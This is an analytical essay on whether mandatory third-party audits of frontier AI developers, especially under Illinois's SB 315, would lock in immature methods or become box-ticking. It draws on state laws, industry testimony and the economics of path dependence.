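# The lock-in and checkbox objection to mandatory audits of frontier AI developers

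## What the objection says and which laws it is aimed at

An audit mandate legally requires a company to have an outside party check it and report the result. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois have written such a requirement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Illinois has had one in law since July 2026. Critics object that a law passed this early would fix provisional methods in place and produce audits that satisfy the rules without reducing the risk. The first complaint is about lock-in, in which a worse method stays in use because switching is costly or needs everyone to move together. The second is about box-ticking, or what the accounting scholar Michael Power called rituals of verification. Both trade associations that oppose audits and researchers who want them make the objection.

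State laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, these thresholds are materially identical in California, New York and Illinois. The laws target catastrophic risk, which in Illinois means the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

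Each large developer must publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A typical framework sets capability thresholds above which the developer treats a model as dangerous, names the tests that show whether a model has crossed them, and lists the safeguards that then apply.

An outsider can check a developer in two ways. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the evaluator might give the model a sealed test network, ask it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. A governance audit checks the developer's processes, controls and decisions against stated requirements, called audit criteria. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests its framework promised, whether it ran them before release, who read the results, and whether the promised safeguards were put in place. A company can pass a governance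 audit and still release a dangerous model if its framework required too little. The Illinois duty is for a governance audit, and much of the argument about it is confused because people on both sides conflate the two kinds of check.

### Three state laws and one audit duty

Three states have frontier AI laws. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and on 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as close enough to amount to a de facto national standard. The law firm Akerman pointed out that the California and New York laws lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Only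 Illinois requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

New York nearly became the first state to mandate audits. When the RAISE Act became law in December 2025, it required an independent third party to audit the developer's safety and security protocols every year, with a summary report for the public and for the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped the audit duty entirely, which brought New York into line with California,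 and also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a less neutral account, describing the provision as "quietly stripped" after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that California's working group on AI policy had also recommended third-party audits, but the legislature left them out.

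The New York episode is weak evidence about lock-in. Legislators removed the duty only about three months after it became law, before any auditor had done anything under it. Replacing an audit method that companies and auditors already use may be harder than removing an unused clause.

### What the trade associations said

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's sponsor, filed its main text on 11 May 2026, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 ten days later. The audit duty drew most of the criticism. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* reported from a House hearing that industry groups largely accepted the bill's goals but argued that the audits were premature.

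The trade association NetChoice (2026) went furthest. Amy Bos, its vice president of government affairs, told the House Executive Committee on 26 May that frontier safety has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodology, so companies would be penalised for failing to do something nobody can do. She also argued that if the bill does not define "unreasonable" risk or "meaningful" oversight, auditors have nothing to measure against and the audit requirement "becomes theater". She added that money spent on auditors would be taken from capabilities and safety research, and that investors would place a lower value on developers in a state with unclear rules. NetChoice asked the committee to strike the audit provisions, or at least to commission an independent study and delay the requirement until the study was done and the missing pieces were in place.

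The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned in its 5 June letter to the governor, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), that without a trusted framework the audits risked becoming "process for process's sake". It expected inconsistent evaluations, uncertainty for companies and heavy compliance burdens with no matching public benefit.

TechNet, another industry association, made a narrower point in committee on 20 May. Its representative Ninia Linero, whom Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, quotes, was concerned that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certifications to guide them. The Consumer Technology Association, or CTA (2026), wrote to Edly-Allen two days later that the market had too few qualified auditors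 and no consensus on the standards they should follow. It wanted Illinois to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked out. (It also mentioned that enactment would probably lower the state's place in CTA's own scorecard of innovation-friendly states.)

Not all of the companies that will have to pay for the audits shared these views. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill, and Anthropic's recommendations were among those that shaped the later amendments. Their support could mean that the audits are workable, or that the audits will require little of them, as someone worried about box-ticking would expect, so it is weak evidence either way.

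Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, also objected that the audits are an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. The requirement currently doesn't apply to firms with revenues under $500 million, but Kudon argued, according to Schweikert's report, that $500 million will stop being much money as the industry grows. That argument is about which firms should be audited, not whether the audits would be any good.

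### NetChoice's complaints and the text of the Act

NetChoice's testimony contains the most detailed version of the box-ticking charge, but several of the details are wrong. The table compares them with the Act's definitions and with Section 10, which sets out the framework and audit duties.

| NetChoice's complaint | What the Illinois General Assembly passed |
|---|---|
| The bill bans deployment that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and does not define "unreasonable" | Neither the definitions nor Section 10 contains the ban or the phrase |
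| "Child safety risk" depends on "severe emotional distress", which is subjective | Neither term appears in the definitions or Section 10 |
| "Meaningful" human oversight has no definition | Correct. The words "no meaningful human oversight" are part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and none exist for frontier safety | The phrase is in Section 10(d), and the Act names no particular set of standards |
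| The bill has no framework for certifying auditors | Correct. The Act asks for "demonstrated competence" and bars financial ties between auditor and developer |
| The bill has no standards for what audits should assess | Largely wrong. The auditor assesses compliance with Section 10, which includes the duty to follow the published framework, and the Act lists what the report must contain |
| Penalties run up to $3 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one |

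The two missing terms appear in another bill from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Representative Daniel Didech introduced as HB 4705. The bill bars the use or deployment of a model that would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk, and it defines child safety risk partly by severe emotional distress. NetChoice was probably reusing criticism of that bill. It cannot have been working only from an old draft of SB 315, because it quotes the "demonstrated competence" clause and the 2028 start date. The 11 May text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), had neither of these, and it also lacked the two terms NetChoice attacks.

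This substantially weakens NetChoice's version of the argument. Its claim that vague terms would turn audits into theatre relied on a "no unreasonable risk" standard that no Illinois auditor will have to apply. The surviving term, "meaningful" oversight, helps determine which dangers a framework must cover. An auditor might encounter it when checking whether a developer left out a scenario that belonged in its framework, but it is not the standard for the audit as a whole.

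The box-ticking charge against Illinois can still hold, but it should rest on vague commitments in the developer's framework rather than on the statute's adjectives. Under Section 10, the developer writes the framework and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. If the framework commits the developer to nothing definite, the developer cannot fail the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, gives the example of a promise that "we may also solicit external expert input" and says nobody can meaningfully audit such a commitment.

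### The feasibility study that CCIA preferred

CCIA asked Illinois to find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to hold them to those standards, and whether the state needs to license them. It cited Connecticut and Virginia as models and discussed Virginia at more length. In its view, Virginia had recognised that a state must first establish whether a viable system of independent verification exists.

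The Virginia measure has sensible terms of reference. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires that commission to evaluate a framework for independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that would assess AI models and applications against standards for preventing injury and property damage. CCIA's letter names a different body, a "Department of Innovation and Technology", as the evaluator. The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether measurable metrics for them exist, what standards and methods people use now, what other states do, and what the scheme would cost. If it favours a framework, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. A committee-approved budget amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS* (2026), put the cost of the work at $25,000.

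Virginia is a weaker precedent for Illinois than CCIA suggested, partly because it is studying a voluntary scheme that would not require frontier developers to admit auditors. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea and backed the bill, says companies would choose whether to have their products verified. Those that did would earn a seal of approval and some evidentiary support if they were sued.

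Virginia's bill as introduced would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence straight away, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). Its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told Radio IQ in *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) that he turned it into a study because President Trump's executive order on state AI laws threatened $1.48 billion in broadband funding for the state. By his account, then, the change did not come from caution about immature methods, though he added that the delay would let Virginia learn from other states. By October he was promising regulation in the 2027 session regardless, and the subjects he listed in Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026) were chatbots, children's online safety and privacy.

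CCIA also did not mention that a feasibility study can show whether metrics and methods exist today but cannot test the lock-in and box-ticking worries. Those worries are about how companies and auditors behave once the law compels an audit, and how quickly they replace an old method with a better one. Nobody in the state under study is under that duty yet, so the evidence has to come from mandates already in force, in AI or elsewhere.

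### The same worry among people who want audits

This objection does not come only from trade associations, whose members might simply dislike being audited. The most thorough recent case for auditing frontier developers contains the same worry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. Its list of urgent challenges begins with keeping the quality of audits high, so that auditing does not "devolve into a checkbox exercise" or lag behind changes in the industry, which is close to the lock-in concern.

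According to the paper, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It therefore recommends that findings state explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. It sorts audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor can check without relying on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, in the authors' view. The paper also recommends a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Unlike NetChoice, it supports starting audits now at the feasible levels and funding the research that would make the others possible. Several of its authors work at organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the service but also have an interest in demand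 for it. If anything, that interest makes their admission about checkboxes more telling.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law, on 10 November 2026. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm. They also expect California's early implementation choices to shape how the state manages these risks for years, an effect known as path dependence. They favour laws that generate evidence, and want to build the capacity to verify what companies disclose. California's law does not mandate audits, so the report is not a judgement on Illinois's law. It does cover the risks of both acting too early and waiting, whereas the trade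 associations' letters mostly cover only one.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called SB 315 a positive development but had a slightly different worry. In Schweikert's report, he asked whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or let modest standards "get locked in as the long-term norm". Even if audit methods improved every year, the law could still require only that a company comply with a document it wrote itself. His worry is a reason to require more than SB 315 does, whereas the trade associations wanted less, but both objections rest on the same lock-in mechanism.

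### The reply from NYU Stern

Ten days after Pritzker signed the bill, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answered the trade associations and called their argument weak. Its reply has three parts, which do not all address the same point.

The audit duty does not begin until 2028, which gives developers, regulators and auditors time to prepare. This is a fair answer to the complaint that no auditors exist. The first version of the bill had audits starting in 2027, so the legislature had already made a concession on timing. The delay does not prevent box-ticking, though, since a company can use the extra year to write a framework that is easy to satisfy.

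Supporters also claim that expertise and standards will grow once the law requires someone to pay for them. Critics largely expect the same development but disagree about its consequences. If the mandate produces auditing standards by 2028, those standards will reflect what auditors know how to do by then. Supporters consider this the start of an industry, while critics worry that the early standards will become the norm. Who is right depends on how easily the standards can be changed later, and neither the NYU Stern piece nor the trade associations' letters offer evidence on that.

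Finally, the audit verifies only whether the developer complied with its own framework. It does not judge whether the model is safe or the safeguards are adequate, and the benchmarks for those questions remain contested. This narrow scope partly weakens the complaint about immature methods, because checking whether a company did what it said it would do is an older and more settled practice than measuring what a model can do. But it also makes the audit easier to pass without changing anything. NYU Stern more or less concedes this when it says that for the law to work, developers must write concrete frameworks with verifiable processes and auditors must improve their methods. It would like the state's emergency management agency to issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit is, and it wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks themselves.

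### Five claims

The objection runs together several claims that can be true or false separately. Written out, they are these:

1. The methods that auditors can use on frontier developers today are immature.
2. A mandate passed now makes those methods the standard.
3. Auditors and regulators then replace the methods more slowly than researchers improve on them.
4. Companies and auditors satisfy the audit criteria without changing the risk.
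5. The result is worse than no mandate, or worse than a later one.

The lock-in objection needs claims 1, 2, 3 and 5, and it fails if any of them is false. If the methods are already good, claim 1 is false and fixing them in place does little harm. If the law leaves the choice of method open and auditors keep trying different ones, claim 2 is false and there is no standard to get stuck with. Claim 3 compares how quickly the profession revises its methods with how quickly better ones appear. A profession that revises its methods every five years is too slow only if something clearly better turns up well before the five years are out. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that supported the Illinois bill, told legislators that model capabilities double every four months, but that figure can't be applied directly to claim 3 because it measures models rather than audit methods. A technique for testing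 models might well become outdated at roughly that pace, while a technique for checking who signed off a release decision would probably last much longer.

If claim 5 is false, the mandate can still be worth having even if the first three claims are true, because a second-rate, locked-in audit may be better than no audit.

The box-ticking argument depends only on claims 4 and 5. It applies even when audit methods are mature, because a company can satisfy a mature, regularly updated set of criteria without reducing the danger. The company might not carry out its policies and the auditor might fail to notice, or it might faithfully carry out the wrong policies. The lock-in argument does not depend on claim 4. Auditors might work hard and catch some real faults using a method that is still much worse than the one that would have replaced it.

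Both halves of the objection share claim 5, and the critics support it least. An audit that changes nothing still uses money that, according to NetChoice, would otherwise go to research. False assurance, which is more confidence in a clean audit opinion than the audit's power to find faults justifies, would be a greater harm. It occurs if a regulator or a customer relaxes because of a report that could not have found the problem. Whether anyone would do so is an empirical question that the trade associations' statements do not address.

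The claim also compares a mandate now with both no mandate and a later one, and the two comparisons need different evidence. For the first, a critic has to show that the mandate's drawbacks outweigh the value of whatever the audits catch. The second requires evidence that audit methods would mature in the meantime without a mandate, and that the improvement would be worth the years of unaudited development. The catalyst argument from NYU Stern is that methods would not mature this way, because few people have a reason to pay for better ones without a mandate. CTA wanted Illinois to wait for results from the California and New York laws, neither of which requires audits.

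NetChoice and CCIA argue for claims 1, 4 and 5, and CTA argues for claim 1 and for delay. In their written statements on SB 315, none of the three argues for claim 2 or claim 3, which make up the lock-in case. That case comes from Iwry and the Carnegie report, and Brundage and colleagues make a similar point when they warn of audits that lag behind the industry. Illinois legislators therefore heard least from the bill's opponents about the lock-in case, which is arguably the most disinterested part of the objection.

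Writing a law to answer one half of the objection also tends to strengthen the other half. Detailed audit criteria are harder for a company to satisfy with little effort, which weakens claim 4, but they contain more that can go out of date, which makes claims 2 and 3 more likely to hold. Loose criteria have the opposite effects. The Illinois legislature leaned towards loose criteria by referring to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, so the box-ticking half of the objection applies more naturally to its law.

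### The complaint that no auditors exist

The most common objection to SB 315 was that qualified auditors don't exist, which is separate from the five claims. NPR Illinois reported that one witness at the House hearing said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". If nobody is qualified, then in 2028 developers will either break the law or hire someone unqualified. Critics who warn of lock-in or box-ticking expect instead that audits will take place, but will be hard to change or easy to pass. A critic who holds both that the audits are impossible and that they will be an empty routine has to explain how the first would lead to the second.

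When competent auditors are scarce and the deadline is fixed, companies hire whoever will sign, and the habits of those first auditors become standard practice. Senator John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said of the early draft that he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor. Later amendments added the competence requirement. A shortage of auditors in 2028 could make claims 2 and 4 more likely to come true, but it is a separate problem with different remedies. More time, training and accreditation can cure a shortage, but they would not stop a well-staffed, accredited profession from checking the wrong things, or from continuing to check them long after better tests had become available.

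## How to tell whether an early audit method will be hard to replace

Claims 2 and 3 together imply that an audit method will stay in use after it stops being a good one, because a law makes it the standard and the profession is then slow to drop it. Economists have studied such cases, which they call path dependence, since the 1980s. They have worked out what makes a practice hard to replace, but they still disagree about how often bad practices persist.

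### The typewriter and the typist

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. QWERTY had no commanding lead at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were soon selling typewriters without typebars, which could not jam in this way and so could use a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY too.

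David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people trained on it, and a layout was more useful to a typist if many offices had it. Each person who learned QWERTY therefore made it a better choice for the next. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists couldn't retrain cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

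Similarly, an audit firm can rewrite a checklist more easily than it can retrain the people who learned the job from it, and the regulators and customers who read the reports would also have to change their habits. David adds that employers had little reason to pay for typing lessons, because a typist could take the skill to another firm. An audit firm that pays to retrain its staff also risks losing them to a competitor.

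### When more users make a method more attractive

The economist Brian Arthur modelled this mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, buyers choose one after another between two technologies, A and B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and each technology is worth more when more people already have it.

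For a buyer who leans towards A, A is worth a + r × (earlier buyers of A) and B is worth b + r × (earlier buyers of B), where a is larger than b. She chooses B once its lead in earlier buyers exceeds (a − b)/r. If her preference for A is worth 3 points and each earlier buyer adds 0.1, B needs a lead of just over 30. After that, buyers of both kinds pick B and its lead can only grow. B can reach that lead without being better than A if enough B-leaning buyers happen to come early.

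*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that the winning technology is not necessarily the efficient choice and that standard taxes or subsidies can't easily dislodge it. This result depends on increasing returns. If wider use makes a technology less attractive, for instance by driving up the price of a scarce input, both technologies generally keep a share of the market and neither becomes locked in.

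A critic who expects lock-in therefore has to show that an audit method becomes more attractive to auditors as more of them use it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, lists four sources of this effect, taken from Arthur's work, and each has a plausible counterpart in auditing:

- **Set-up costs.** An auditor has to arrange secure access to a developer's records and systems before it can find anything, and that work may suit only one method.
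- **Learning.** Auditors get better at the method they practise.
- **Coordination.** A regulator can compare reports on two developers more easily if both auditors worked the same way.
- **Expectations.** Firms train staff in the method they think regulators will accept, which helps to make it the accepted method.

The strength of these effects in frontier AI is hard to estimate while so few firms conduct audits. Of these, a mandate probably strengthens coordination the most, because it creates a regulator who reads all the reports.

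### An illustration with two audit methods

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an auditor's payoff from a method is its quality plus 4 times the share of auditors who use it. The old method has a quality of 5 and the new one a quality of 7.

| Share of auditors on the new method | Payoff from the old method | Payoff from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 7 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 25% | 8 | 8 |
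| 50% | 7 | 9 |
| 100% | 5 | 11 |

Suppose an auditor gets 7 + 4x from using the new method and 5 + 4(1 − x) from using the old one, where x is the share of auditors using the new method. When everyone uses the old method, each auditor gets 9 and would get only 7 by switching alone, so nobody switches, although they would all get 11 if they moved together. The tipping point is 25%, where the two methods are equally good for an auditor. If a smaller share has tried the new method, those auditors do better by going back, but once the share is larger, the others do better by following them.

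A mandate can cause this trap. If the law makes every auditor use the old method in the first year, they all start in the top row of the table and have no reason to switch, even after the requirement lapses. If the requirement stays, and an auditor loses 3 points in penalties or legal risk for using anything else, the tipping point rises from 25% to 62.5%.

A mandate can also end the trap. If the law requires every auditor to adopt the new method on the same date, they go from 9 to 11 and nobody gains by going back. Pierson gives a real example, the British government's shift to the metric system, which would have been difficult or impossible through the market. He warns against reading too much into it, because the switch itself was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to move at once.

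Railways are a harder case. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another, and changing it later requires physical conversion as well as agreement with neighbouring lines. Retraining auditors is comparable to that physical conversion. If each auditor loses 6 points by retraining and gains 2 points a year from a joint switch, it takes three years to recover the loss. A legislature that expects a still better method in two years might reasonably skip this one.

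The trap also has a limit that critics tend to overlook. It holds only while the new method's quality advantage is smaller than the 4 points an auditor gains by matching everyone else. Once researchers raise the new method's quality above 9, a single auditor does better by switching, and the others follow without legal intervention. In a field that improves quickly, this kind of lock-in might delay better methods by some years without blocking them.

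But that escape works only if auditors are rewarded for quality. The developer hires the auditor and may not pay extra for a method that finds more of its faults. The auditor could then gain almost nothing by switching, however good the new method is, and the tipping point would be 50%. So someone judging claim 3 should find out who pays for better audits, as well as how fast the research is moving.

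### Why a law is harder to replace than a product

Pierson argues that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. An inventor can sell a better product to one customer at a time, but adopting a better rule takes a majority. Public bodies seldom have competitors that would replace them if they did their work badly. Their performance is hard to measure, so mistakes go unnoticed or people disagree about what caused them. Legislators sometimes make their laws hard to reverse on purpose, because their opponents may win the next election.

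Politicians' short time horizons also make an audit method harder to replace. Pierson cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who reportedly refused in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Replacing an audit method is similarly unattractive because auditors and officials bear the burden immediately, while the benefit comes later and may never be visible.

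These are reasons to expect inertia, but we can't tell from them how long it will last. Pierson accepts that ordinary policies are easier to change than the basic rules of political institutions. His argument suggests that an audit method becomes harder to replace with each year of use, as audit firms, compliance departments and officials invest in it. A review in the second year of a mandate is therefore likely to meet less resistance than one in the tenth.

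### Was the keyboard really a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the keyboard story and the theory that rests on it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

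The two critics eventually found a copy of the Navy report at the headquarters of a group called Dvorak International, and they describe it in their popular account, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists retrained on the Dvorak layout became 75% faster, compared with 28% for eighteen typists who had extra training on QWERTY. But the two groups were measured in different ways, and the critics calculate that one of these differences alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) went further and concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

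The most famous case of lock-in may therefore not be one. This doesn't refute Arthur's model, which shows that an inferior method can become locked in, but it is a reason not to assume that an old method must be a bad one. Anyone who says that an audit method is locked in needs a comparison with the alternative, preferably one not run by someone selling that alternative.

### Three degrees of path dependence

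Their second criticism is more useful for judging a law. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide path dependence into three degrees, according to whether anyone could have done better:

| Degree | Definition | An example from auditing |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but causes no loss | Every auditor keeps the report format that the first firm happened to use, and it works as well as any other |
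| Second | The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time | Auditors settle on document review and interviews, and years later an unforeseen technique proves far better |
| Third | The choice is worse, and people had or still have a feasible way to do better that they don't take | A legislature names a method that specialists already expect to become obsolete, and includes no way to update it |

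Only the third degree supports the lock-in objection. The objection is advice to lawmakers, who gain nothing from being told to avoid a harmless habit or a loss that nobody could have foreseen. If changing course now would do more harm than good, the loss is regrettable but there is nothing to correct. A critic therefore has to name a feasible alternative the legislature could have chosen and show that it would have been better, even with its drawbacks counted.

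Legislators can avoid the loss from lock-in without knowing what the better audit method will be, if they can foresee that one is likely to appear and that their law would keep auditors from using it. A review clause, or a reference to the standards current at the time of each audit, might be a feasible alternative to delay. If one of these would prevent most of the loss without years of unaudited development, the lock-in argument is a reason to redraft the bill rather than postpone it.

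Liebowitz and Margolis think that third-degree cases are rare in markets, because anyone who sees a better path can make money by leading others onto it. Their example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, a rival format that could record for longer, launched there in 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. The companies behind each format could expect to profit if it won, so they spent heavily to recruit partners and cut prices.

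An audit method usually has no such owner. Other firms can copy a published procedure without paying whoever developed it, and no firm can sell its clients a way out of a method the law requires. Pierson argues more generally that private actors can't patent an institution or raise venture capital to build one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) similarly limit their conclusion to private markets, where they say claims of harmful lock-in lack empirical support. They say less is known about other settings, so their scepticism is weakest where the audit objection applies.

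In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) replied that the three-degree scheme is of limited use to historians and misleading for economic policy. Pierson also defends studying losses that nobody could have avoided, because they help explain how societies got where they are. But he grants that the sensible standard for policy is probably whether a loss can be remedied. Whether to pass an audit mandate is a policy question, so it is fair to hold the critics to that standard.

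### Seven ways the law can fix a method

A mandate can fix an audit method in several places, and some are much easier to change than others. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| What fixes the method | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The statute names it | The legislature and the governor | Months if a majority wants to, otherwise indefinitely |
| The law adopts a dated edition of a private standard | The standards body, and then the legislature or agency | Usually years, because both have to act |
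| An agency rule prescribes it | The agency, after public notice and comment | Often a year or more, and longer if someone sues |
| Agency guidance recommends it | The agency alone | Weeks or months |
| A safe harbour protects companies or auditors that use it | Whoever wrote the safe harbour | As slowly as the statute or rule that contains it |
| Auditors learn it in training | Professional bodies, universities and audit firms | Years, and partly through retirement |
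| Courts treat it as the normal standard of care | Judges and juries, case by case | Years, with no timetable |

Naming a method in a statute is the clearest way to lock it in. Requiring a dated edition of a private standard can be worse, even though it looks more flexible, because the standards body may publish an improved edition that has no legal force. US federal agencies can adopt only a specific edition of an outside standard, so they must act again to adopt the next one.

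Workplace chemical limits show how hard an early standard can be to replace. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted hundreds of exposure limits, most of which came from a 1968 list by a private body of industrial hygienists. OSHA tried to update them together in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out the new rule in 1992, and most of the old limits were still in force decades later. This is a better precedent for the lock-in objection than the QWERTY keyboard, because the limits stayed even though specialists and OSHA agreed that many of them were out of date.

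An agency rule leaves the audit method to a body that can specialise in it. Congress took this approach to company audits in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a new standard-setting board. But an agency can also write a provisional measure into so many rules that removing it requires a separate project, as American financial regulators did with credit ratings.

Guidance is the easiest to revise, and in principle nobody has to follow it, but a cautious company often treats it as binding because that is the simplest way to avoid an argument with the regulator. Even then, the lock-in is weaker than under a rule, and it ends when the agency publishes new guidance.

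A safe harbour protects those who use a method from some legal penalty without requiring anyone to use it, so an auditor who tries something better gives up the protection. How hard the method is to replace depends greatly on how the safe harbour is drafted. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives companies a defence in some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework, and when the publisher revises that framework, companies have a year to catch up. The safe harbour can therefore move everyone at once, like the joint switch in the illustration. But courts in some states have objected to laws that adopt future editions automatically, because this gives lawmaking power to a private body.

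Training and liability can lock in a method that no law mentions. Courts often accept customary practice as evidence of reasonable care, so an auditor who misses a fault can cite common practice in their defense only if they used the usual method. Training and liability are the most likely sources of lock-in in Illinois, whose law refers to generally accepted standards without naming any. They are also the hardest for a legislature to correct, because there is no legal provision to repeal.

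### Are agency rules really so slow?

Many administrative lawyers believe that American agencies have become very slow to make and revise rules, a view known as the ossification thesis. In its best-known statement, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, Thomas McGarity (1992) argued that Congress, the White House and the courts had each added requirements to a once simple procedure. An agency has to publish a proposal, answer comments, analyse costs and benefits, pass White House review and prepare a record that will survive a lawsuit. Having done all this once, it is reluctant to reopen the rule when the facts change, and it may turn to informal guidance instead. If McGarity is right, claim 3 is plausible for any audit method that an agency prescribes by rule.

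Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the ossification thesis and found little support for it. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data from 1983 to 2006 and found that federal agencies issued many rules, and did so fairly quickly. Procedural requirements were associated with faster completion, though the effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. Their follow-up, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), examined the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, a period that began before many of the requirements existed. It found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem.

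These results are evidence against a general claim that agencies can't make rules. They are weaker evidence on whether agencies revise old rules in time, because a count of finished rules omits revisions that nobody attempted. Averages also obscure the contested cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

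A rule on how to audit frontier developers would probably take closer to as long as OSHA's rules than the average rule, because the companies are rich and the subject is technical. But it might pass quickly if the developers wanted it. The evidence is all federal, and state agencies follow different procedures, so a critic of a state law would do better to look at how long that state's agency took to make comparable rules.

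### Waiting also entrenches practice

Delay would not avoid the problem altogether. As David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can easily change a technology's course early on, but they don't yet know enough about its effects. By the time they do, industry and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. The Carnegie report's "evidence dilemma" is a recent version of this argument.

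Critics of early mandates usually cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of early knowledge, but the second half, the difficulty of changing what is already established, also applies to audit methods. If a state postpones its mandate for five years, developers and the organisations that test their models will keep developing procedures, contracts and habits. Developers will have more influence over those procedures than they would under a mandate, since they decide which testers to admit and what to show them. In 2031 the legislature might find that the industry had already settled on a method no better than the one legislators had declined to require in 2026. Pierson notes that a subsidy of a given size is more likely to change which technique becomes dominant if it comes early, and the same should be true of a legal requirement.

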